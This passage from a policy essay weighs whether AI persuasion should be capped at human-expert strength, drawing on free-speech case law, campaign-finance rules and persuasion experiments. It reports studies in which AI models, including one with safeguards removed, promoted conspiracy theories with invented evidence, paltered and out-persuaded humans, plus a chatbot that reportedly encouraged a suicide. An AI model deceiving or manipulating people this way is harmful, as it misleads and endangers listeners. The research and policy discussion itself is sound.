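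The U.S. Supreme Court treated limits on spending as limits on speech because they reduce the number of issues people discuss, the depth of the discussion and the size of the audience. A cap on persuasive strength could restrict speech even more directly, since an agent limited to short messages can't discuss issues in as much depth.

*Buckley* doesn't rule out every cap. It concerned political spending, and American courts give less protection to commercial speech such as the landlord's. It also rejected parity as the reason for a limit, so a law designed to prevent deception would raise different questions. But an American legislature could not safely defend a cap on political agents by appealing to parity.

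Even people who favour spending limits might object to a cap on persuasive power. A writer in The New York Review of Books thought that a free society could limit campaign spending but could not dictate the kind of arguments politicians offer. A cap falls between the two, since it lets advocates choose their arguments but limits how persuasive those arguments may be.

Canadian courts give equality more weight. *Libman v. Quebec (A.G.) and the Administration of the Process of Democracy* (Feasby, 1999) quotes a 1997 judgment that derives electoral fairness from the political equality of citizens. In *Harper v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld spending limits of $150,000 nationally and $3,000 in any one district on election advertising by groups other than parties and candidates. The majority accepted that the limits restricted free expression, but thought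 this was justified because they kept the wealthy from dominating debate. The government didn't have to prove that unlimited spending would make elections unfair, since a "reasoned apprehension" of it was enough. Three of the nine judges would have struck down the limits.

A Canadian legislature might therefore be able to cap political agents before anyone had shown that they could swing an election. It would need to be careful about whom the cap weakened. An Ontario law limited groups such as unions to $600,000 of political advertising in the year before an election period. Political parties could spend any amount in the first half of that year and up to $1 million in the second. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Working Families Coalition (Canada) Inc* (2025), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the groups' limit by five votes to four because it let parties drown out everyone else.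 According to the court staff's summary, a spending limit violates the right to vote if it gives anyone a disproportionate voice.

A cap on AI could raise the same problem, because an AI agent may be the only skilled advocate a small group can afford. If a law weakened that agent but still let a national party send out 2,000 canvassers, the group could argue that the party now had a disproportionate voice.

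The European ruling closest to a cap on persuasive power is *Animal Defenders International v. The United Kingdom* (2013). The European Court of Human Rights upheld a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. Animal Defenders International, a British campaign group, had wanted to run a 20-second television advertisement showing a girl in chains in an animal's cage, followed by a chimpanzee in the same position. The majority accepted that a state may protect debate from "distortion by powerful financial groups with advantageous access to influential media". They also thought it important that the ban covered only the most influential and expensive media, which left the group free to use newspapers, posters and the internet.

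The ACE Project, an online reference on elections, notes that the court had earlier ruled against several such bans. Small parties get little news coverage, so paid advertising may be their only way to reach voters.

The 2013 judgment gives a cap some support because it lets a state restrict a medium partly for being powerful. A cap would also be milder than a ban, since agents could still argue as persuasively as human experts. But the judges also relied on the cost of television advertising, which most campaign groups could not afford, and AI agents are cheap. The British government had warned that a small group allowed to advertise might face an avalanche of advertisements from richer opponents. With AI, the small group could at least match its opponents' persuasive strength in any conversation it managed to start.

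### Campaign-finance rules for chatbots

*Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief by Hause Lin for the Canadian research institute Mila, proposes bringing political chatbots under Canada's existing election law. In an experiment during the 2025 federal election, about one in 11 voters who talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney switched their stated vote to him. Canada requires election advertisements to name whoever authorised them, but online content counts as advertising only if it has a "placement cost", a charge for space or for access to an audience. A chatbot on a party's own website usually has no placement cost, so the requirement does not apply to it.

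Lin would treat paid distribution of a chatbot as advertising. Campaigns would also count the cost of building and running a chatbot towards their spending limits, even if they had built it before the election. Partisan chatbots would have to disclose year-round that they were AI and who sponsored them. During regulated periods, sponsors would keep a written record of what the chatbot could promote and which claims it could not make, and officials could ask to see it.

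Officials could enforce these rules far more easily than a cap, and Canadian courts have already accepted spending limits. But a spending limit restrains a campaign less as persuasion gets cheaper. Suppose a conversation costs $60 with a canvasser and 10 cents with an AI agent. A group limited to $150,000 could pay for 2,500 conversations with canvassers or 1.5 million with the agent, before counting the cost of finding people to talk to. Spending limits also don't restrict how persuasive each conversation is, so two groups could spend the same amount and one could still be twice as persuasive per conversation. And they would not help the tenant, because election spending limits don't apply to her landlord.

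### Whose speech an agent's words are

These free-speech cases all concern people and organisations. An AI agent composes its own sentences, but that gives supporters of the cap only a weak argument that it restricts a machine and not the people or organisations using it. A charity's hired canvassers plainly speak for it, even though it doesn't choose every word they say.

Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a British Columbia tribunal found the airline liable for misleading information from its website's chatbot. The case did not concern free speech, but if a charity is liable for its agent's false claims, it can reasonably ask the law to protect the agent's true claims.

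Protecting someone's speech doesn't mean protecting every way of amplifying it. A city can limit a loudspeaker's volume without denying that the words belong to the speaker. Persuasive strength resembles volume in one respect, since the AI in the British experiments seems to have won mainly by saying more. But unlike turning down a loudspeaker, shortening an agent's messages removes some of its arguments.

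### Equality of arms

In trials, the principle of *equality of arms* requires that each side have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to the other. The principle does not limit an advocate's skill, and a defendant can't complain that the other side hired a better barrister, but courts can require help for the weaker side. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had denied a fair trial to two campaigners whom McDonald's had sued for libel, because it had given them no legal aid.

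The principle therefore supports giving people access to good agents more than it supports weakening other people's agents. But trials have safeguards that most persuasion lacks. A judge hears both sides and can stop a lawyer who misleads the court, whereas a voter may hear from only one campaign and never learn how the other would have replied.

Many courts also limit the length of written arguments and the time for speeches. These limits restrict throughput, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they slowed down their AI, and they apply to brilliant and mediocre lawyers alike. They are a good precedent for limiting the length of every political agent's messages, but not for limiting how often an agent may win.

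### Equality at which level

When every side has a similar agent, fairness between advocates gives no reason to prefer the expert level to any other. Two campaigns with identical agents are equal whether each conversation moves voters 2 points, 7 points or 13, and they would also be equal if the law banned both agents.

Setting the cap at the expert level matters when some sides still argue through people, but it mainly protects those who can hire experts. Matching AI agents to volunteers would require a cap of about 4.7 points, the effect of the random laypeople. Campaigns with professional canvassers would then have an advantage over everyone else, including small groups that had only an AI agent, unless the law capped the canvassers too. A cap at the expert level therefore leaves volunteers at a disadvantage to experts, but it prevents the larger disadvantage they would face against uncapped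 AI agents.

A better reason to set the cap near expert level is that a campaign refused by an AI company may need to fall back on human canvassers. This reason is strongest while a few companies control the most persuasive models and nobody checks whether those models serve all sides equally well. It weakens if the campaign can soon download an equally persuasive model, and it disappears if there are no longer enough skilled canvassers to hire. It doesn't require exact parity, since a side that trails by a point or two per conversation can still win with a better case. If most campaigns come to use agents of similar strength, the choice between a limit of 7 points and one of 13 will have to depend on how the conversations affect voters.

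## Whether protecting listeners justifies the cap

Listeners may need protection even when every campaign, charity and landlord has an equally persuasive agent. The best argument for capping agents at the level of human experts is that people have had thousands of years to get used to skilled human persuaders and almost no time to get used to anything more persuasive.

### Defences fitted to human persuaders

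People protect themselves from persuasion partly by habit, as when they expect a salesman to exaggerate, ask a friend before signing, or distrust a stranger who wants an answer today. Laws also protect them. Many countries let people cancel a contract within days of signing it on the doorstep, which helps only if the salesman's influence fades once he has left. Human persuaders also have limits, because a letting agent gets tired, runs out of figures and goes home. On this view, expert human persuasion is the strongest that people are known to withstand, and rule-makers have no experience with anything stronger.

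AI may already weaken one of these defences. Listeners with time to think can come up with counterarguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that AI's long, rapid messages left less room for this than the humans' shorter, slower ones. If so, AI's effect should have faded faster, because attitudes that people adopt without much scrutiny usually do. The follow-up found no sign of this. After 5 to 10 months, AI had kept about 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, though the humans' share is so uncertain that it could be as high as a quarter. The follow-up therefore can't rule out that AI got past its listeners' scrutiny.

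A chatty manner can also make people less wary. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". But a chatbot can be chatty without being as persuasive as a human expert, so a cap wouldn't prevent this.

The larger problem with the argument is that people don't resist human experts very well. In the British experiments, roughly a quarter to a third of those who had opposed a policy supported it after one chat with a human stranger. Human fraudsters empty people's bank accounts, and human propagandists have helped to start wars. Societies have long survived this level of influence, but it may still do considerable harm, as tobacco did for centuries before anyone measured its effects.

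People also developed their defences against persuasion when expert persuaders were scarce. Most people never argue with a champion debater, and few meet a professional fundraiser more than occasionally. If every company had an agent that good, someone might deal with several in a day. A cap at expert strength would permit this, and nobody has tested whether the habits that protect people from an occasional expert also work against experts they face constantly.

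### The line as a precaution

Supporters can reply that they never meant expert strength as a moral boundary, and that they chose it as a precaution until more is known, because people have no experience with stronger persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) argues for precaution because no human reviews most of the conversations that AI systems hold. It adds that an AI can adjust its tactics to each reply, and can shift someone's views over a long relationship in steps too small to notice. These are good reasons for care with AI persuasion, but they apply to weak agents as well as strong ones, so they don't support setting the cap at the expert level in particular.

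The reply fits the evidence better than a claim that persuasion becomes wrong at expert strength. But anyone who proposes a precaution should say what would justify lifting it. Experimenters have already exposed thousands of people to persuasion stronger than a human expert's on policy questions, and most of the effect had faded within months. The case for stopping at expert strength would be much weaker if similar experiments on rents, debts and medical decisions found that people regretted decisions made with a stronger agent no more often than those made with a human expert.

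A precautionary cap also has a downside, because some very strong persuasion helps the listener. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something else. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. Earlier attempts to talk believers out of such theories had mostly failed.

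*Science* later attached a warning to the article. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers had found that they screened participants inconsistently and that outsiders struggled to reproduce some of their exact figures. The corrected data Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

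Nobody gave human experts the same task, so it isn't clear that a cap would have restricted this AI. The researchers suspected that sceptics lose such arguments partly because believers know their theory in far more detail. If so, the human baseline would be low, and a strict cap would make a health ministry's agent roughly as ineffective as human debunkers.

### Whether being convinced is evidence of truth

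Another argument for limiting persuasive strength is that persuasion is supposed to help listeners judge what is true. If an agent could convince anyone of anything, the fact that it convinced someone would be no evidence that its claim was true, because it could have convinced her of the opposite just as well.

Suppose an agent argues for 100 true claims and 100 false ones, each with a different listener. A moderate persuader convinces 60 of the listeners who hear a true claim and 30 of those who hear a false one. The chance that a convinced listener is right is then:

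> 60 / (60 + 30) ≈ 67%

Before the conversation, the chance that her agent's claim was true was 50%, so being convinced tells her something. An overpowering persuader convinces 95 of the first group and 94 of the second:

> 95 / (95 + 94) ≈ 50.3%

Being convinced by this one tells her almost nothing. But two more invented persuaders show that strength isn't what makes the difference.

| Persuader | Convinced of a true claim | Convinced of a false claim | Chance that a convinced listener is right |
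|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 67% |
| Overpowering | 95 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 50.3% |
| Strong, but much better with true claims | 95 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 76% |
| Weak, and equally good with both | 6 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 50% |

The strong persuader in the third row is the most trustworthy of the four, and the weak one in the last row is as uninformative as a coin toss. Trustworthiness here depends on the ratio of a persuader's success with true claims to its success with false ones.

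When that gap is missing, a persuader's strength still affects how much damage it does. The overpowering persuader leaves 94 people believing something false, compared with 6 for the weak one. When the gap is wide, weakening the persuader does more harm than good. A cap that halved the third persuader's success with both kinds of claim would leave 15 fewer people with a false belief and about 48 fewer with a true one.

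An extremely persuasive agent would be almost as convincing when it argued for false claims as when it argued for true ones. If it convinced 94% of people of false claims and 100% of true ones, a convinced listener would be right only 51.5% of the time. No AI that researchers have tested is close to this. The AI in the British experiments converted fewer than half of those who disagreed. There is also no sudden change in the arithmetic when an agent passes the level of a human expert.

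One experiment suggests that the human baseline has some value for protecting listeners. In the quiz that compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid human persuaders, Claude's lead was larger when both argued for a wrong answer, so the gap in persuasiveness between right and wrong answers was about 7 points narrower for Claude than for the humans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model and quiz questions are unusually clear-cut, so the comparison is worth repeating with current models and human experts.

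### AI that argues for and against conspiracy theories

The best evidence on whether AI persuades better when it is right comes from four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the AI arguing against a theory was nearly always right.

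| AI | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | Fall divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 0.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 0.9 |

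The instructions allowed the AI to lie in every row except the third. On average, these systems were about as good at spreading a false theory as at correcting one. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. Only the largest changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the false theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

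Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to mislead by about two-thirds and barely affected its power to correct. The cut was partly because, in about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it didn't really do so, and belief in those conversations fell by 14 points. A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the conspiracy theories it was told to promote, even without an instruction to be accurate, and belief also fell by 14 points.

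These results weigh against a cap on strength, because a company can protect listeners from false conclusions without weakening its agent's arguments for true ones. A landlord or a campaign can easily delete an instruction, but a developer can build the same behaviour into a model, as GPT-5.2 shows.

Accurate claims aren't enough, though. The instructed model still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. In the most accurate quarter of conversations in each of the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points. The AI chose suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them, a practice called *paltering*. The landlord's agent could do the same by listing five more expensive flats nearby without mentioning that three of them have been empty since spring.

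Listeners are poor at noticing when a persuader misleads them. Those in the British experiments could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up, and the total number of claims predicted a persuader's effect better than the number of accurate claims (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). In the first two conspiracy experiments, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, but an analysis of all four experiments found that the AI got better ratings overall when it argued against a theory. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the AI.

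But people can recover if somebody corrects them. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. It fell to 10% after an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Across the first experiment, such corrections lowered belief by 19 points and left people about 6 points less convinced than when they started. However, the corrections came immediately, from an AI with access to the first conversation, and a tenant has nobody to provide them.

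People were also more careful about what they would repeat. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theories reduced the share of people willing to post in support of them by 24 percentage points. Arguing for the theories raised that share by at most 9 points, an increase not clearly different from zero.

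### When good reasons can wrong someone

Many philosophers would say that what makes persuasion wrong has little to do with how often it works. El-Sayed and colleagues separate *rational persuasion*, which offers facts and sound reasons, from manipulation. On the usual account, manipulation is wrong in itself because it bypasses a person's ability to reason, which rational persuasion respects, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh that wrong. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, goes further and treats offering people reasons on moral questions as an essential way of recognising that they can reason. On this view, a cap that stops an agent from giving an adult its best honest argument is slightly insulting to her.

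If persuasion is wrong because it bypasses someone's reason, an agent's persuasive power is at most a warning sign, since the agent may be persuading people with good arguments. An inspector who finds that an agent gets nine in ten tenants to accept a rent increase should therefore read the agent's messages. The inspector could also have the agent argue the opposite case to other people. If it persuades people just as easily on both sides of a factual question, the evidence can't be what is persuading them.

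Supporters of a cap can reasonably reply that giving reasons and manipulating are hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites real health benefits and also shames a client about their body. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* notes that writers on medical ethics often use "manipulation" for everything between rational persuasion and coercion. A tester can measure how persuasive a message is without deciding where in that range it falls. But that measurement is useful only if persuasiveness is connected to what makes manipulation wrong, and an agent can shame a client without being unusually persuasive.

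Persuading people with good reasons can also be wrong. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful rational persuasion online* that some of the features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong also appear in rational persuasion, and that this is more likely online. Other philosophers have described specific ways that rational persuasion can be wrong.

One is to hold back evidence. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* describes a persuader who sincerely believes a conclusion and argues for it with reasons, but deliberately leaves out a true fact because the listener might draw the wrong lesson from it. This counts as manipulation only if the listener had no compelling reason to expect the omission. By that definition, a chatbot the tenant uses for advice would manipulate her if it hid a rent cut next door because it thought the cut was a misleading exception. The landlord's agent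 might not be manipulating her by doing the same, since she has every reason to expect such an agent to leave things out.

An agent can also choose who hears which argument. Mitchell argues that targeted messages can mislead people even if every message is rational persuasion. A charity's agent could tell animal lovers about its kennels and parents about its school meals. Every word might be true, and each group could still get the wrong idea of where most of the money goes.

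A third way is to leave the listener no room to think. According to *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors and patients, the philosopher Tsai holds that giving a listener reasons can be paternalistic when the persuader acts out of concern for her and distrust of her judgement, conveys that she can't reason well enough, and gets in the way of her reasoning for herself. The article disagrees, and holds that merely offering arguments, without manipulation, isn't paternalistic.

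A landlord's agent hardly acts out of concern for the tenant, so Tsai's account doesn't strictly cover it. But its last condition describes what hearing 37 claims in a quarter of an hour could do to her. Here the autonomy argument comes closest to supporting a limit on AI, but the limit would be on volume and speed. An agent could exceed that limit without persuading anyone, or stay within it while persuading many people with a single excellent point.

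### Other places to draw the line

An *absolute cap* would protect listeners no matter how persuasive human experts are, but it would apply however good the agent's reasons were. If a building has a gas leak, an agent that tells the tenants to leave should convince all of them. An absolute cap low enough to matter in a rent negotiation would forbid this, while a cap at the level of human experts would allow it, because a human caretaker would also convince everyone.

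For listeners, the main advantage of a human baseline is that it roughly accounts for the merits of the case, since experts persuade more people when the evidence is good. If an AI persuades more people than experts do, the difference needs another explanation. That explanation may be innocent, such as a relevant fact that no human knew, so the difference is a reason to investigate further.

A rule-maker could instead require an *advantage for truth*. An agent might have to move people at least twice as far towards true conclusions as towards false ones, with no limit on how persuasive it could be. Of the six systems in the table of conspiracy experiments, only the one told to use accurate arguments would pass. GPT-5.2 would presumably pass too. This rule follows directly from the truth-tracking argument, but testers need to know which conclusions are true. Neither an 8% rent increase nor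 the ten British policies can be true or false. The rule would therefore suit agents that give medical or scientific information much better than those that sell, campaign or negotiate.

A third possibility is to test the agent on listeners who have their own AI to help them. The agent would pass if it moved these people no more than a human expert moves someone without help. For example, if the agent moves unaided listeners by 13 points and aided ones by 7, and experts move unaided listeners by 7, the agent complies. The success of the corrections in the conspiracy experiments gives some reason to think such help could work, and McVerry reports that verification tools made people more sceptical. But a tenant without an assistant would still face the full 13-point effect, and whoever supplied the assistants would gain considerable influence.

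The limits would treat three agents very differently:

| Limit | Convinces everyone of a real gas leak | Beats any human at correcting conspiracy theories | Spreads a false rumour as well as a skilled human liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-expert cap | Allows | Forbids beyond the margin | Allows |
| Low absolute cap | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids if the effect is large |
| Advantage for truth | Allows | Allows | Forbids unless it is far better with truths |
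| Listeners with their own AI | Allows, if human experts also convince everyone | Depends on the assistants | Forbids only if the rumour still beats the human baseline |

The expert cap performs worst in the last two columns. A separate rule against lying would correct the result in the last column, but then the protection would come from that rule rather than from the cap.

Labels are a milder alternative to a cap because they don't limit how persuasive an AI can be. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, proposes that AI salespeople in augmented reality, which adds virtual objects and characters to people's surroundings, should look different from real people, announce when they are promoting something and name their sponsor. That would help people decide whether to talk to one, but it probably wouldn't make the conversation less persuasive.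 Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't weaken their effect, and Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that talking to an AI also reduced these beliefs in people who thought it was human.

All of these limits concern the average listener, but some people are much easier to persuade than others. In the conspiracy experiments, the estimated difference between hearing the case for a theory and the case against it was 17.5 points among the quarter of people who were hardest to persuade, and 39.1 points among the quarter who were easiest. An agent exactly at the limit on average could be well over it with the easiest quarter. Such people are hard to identify. Those who trusted AI were easier to persuade and frequent AI users were harder, but age, race, religion and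 politics made no reliable difference among these adults.

Lower limits for children and people in crisis therefore need a justification other than adults' average scores. Children have had less time to learn the defences that the case for an expert cap relies on, and someone who has just been bereaved or can't pay the rent may be unable to use them. Measuring the expert baseline on such people would raise the cap that is meant to protect them, because a skilled salesman is probably very good at persuading them. A rule-maker could forbid agents that sell or campaign from approaching children at all, which is easier to check than a lower cap.

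People in crisis are a harder case. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. Nothing suggests that the chatbot was more persuasive than a human expert, so a cap at that level might not have restricted it. A lower limit on everything an agent says to people in crisis would weaken an agent trying to persuade someone to call a doctor or stay with a friend. The limit should therefore depend on what the agent is trying to get the person to do. For example, a lender's agent should stop selling when a borrower says she is desperate, but a crisis line's agent should be free to argue as well as it can.
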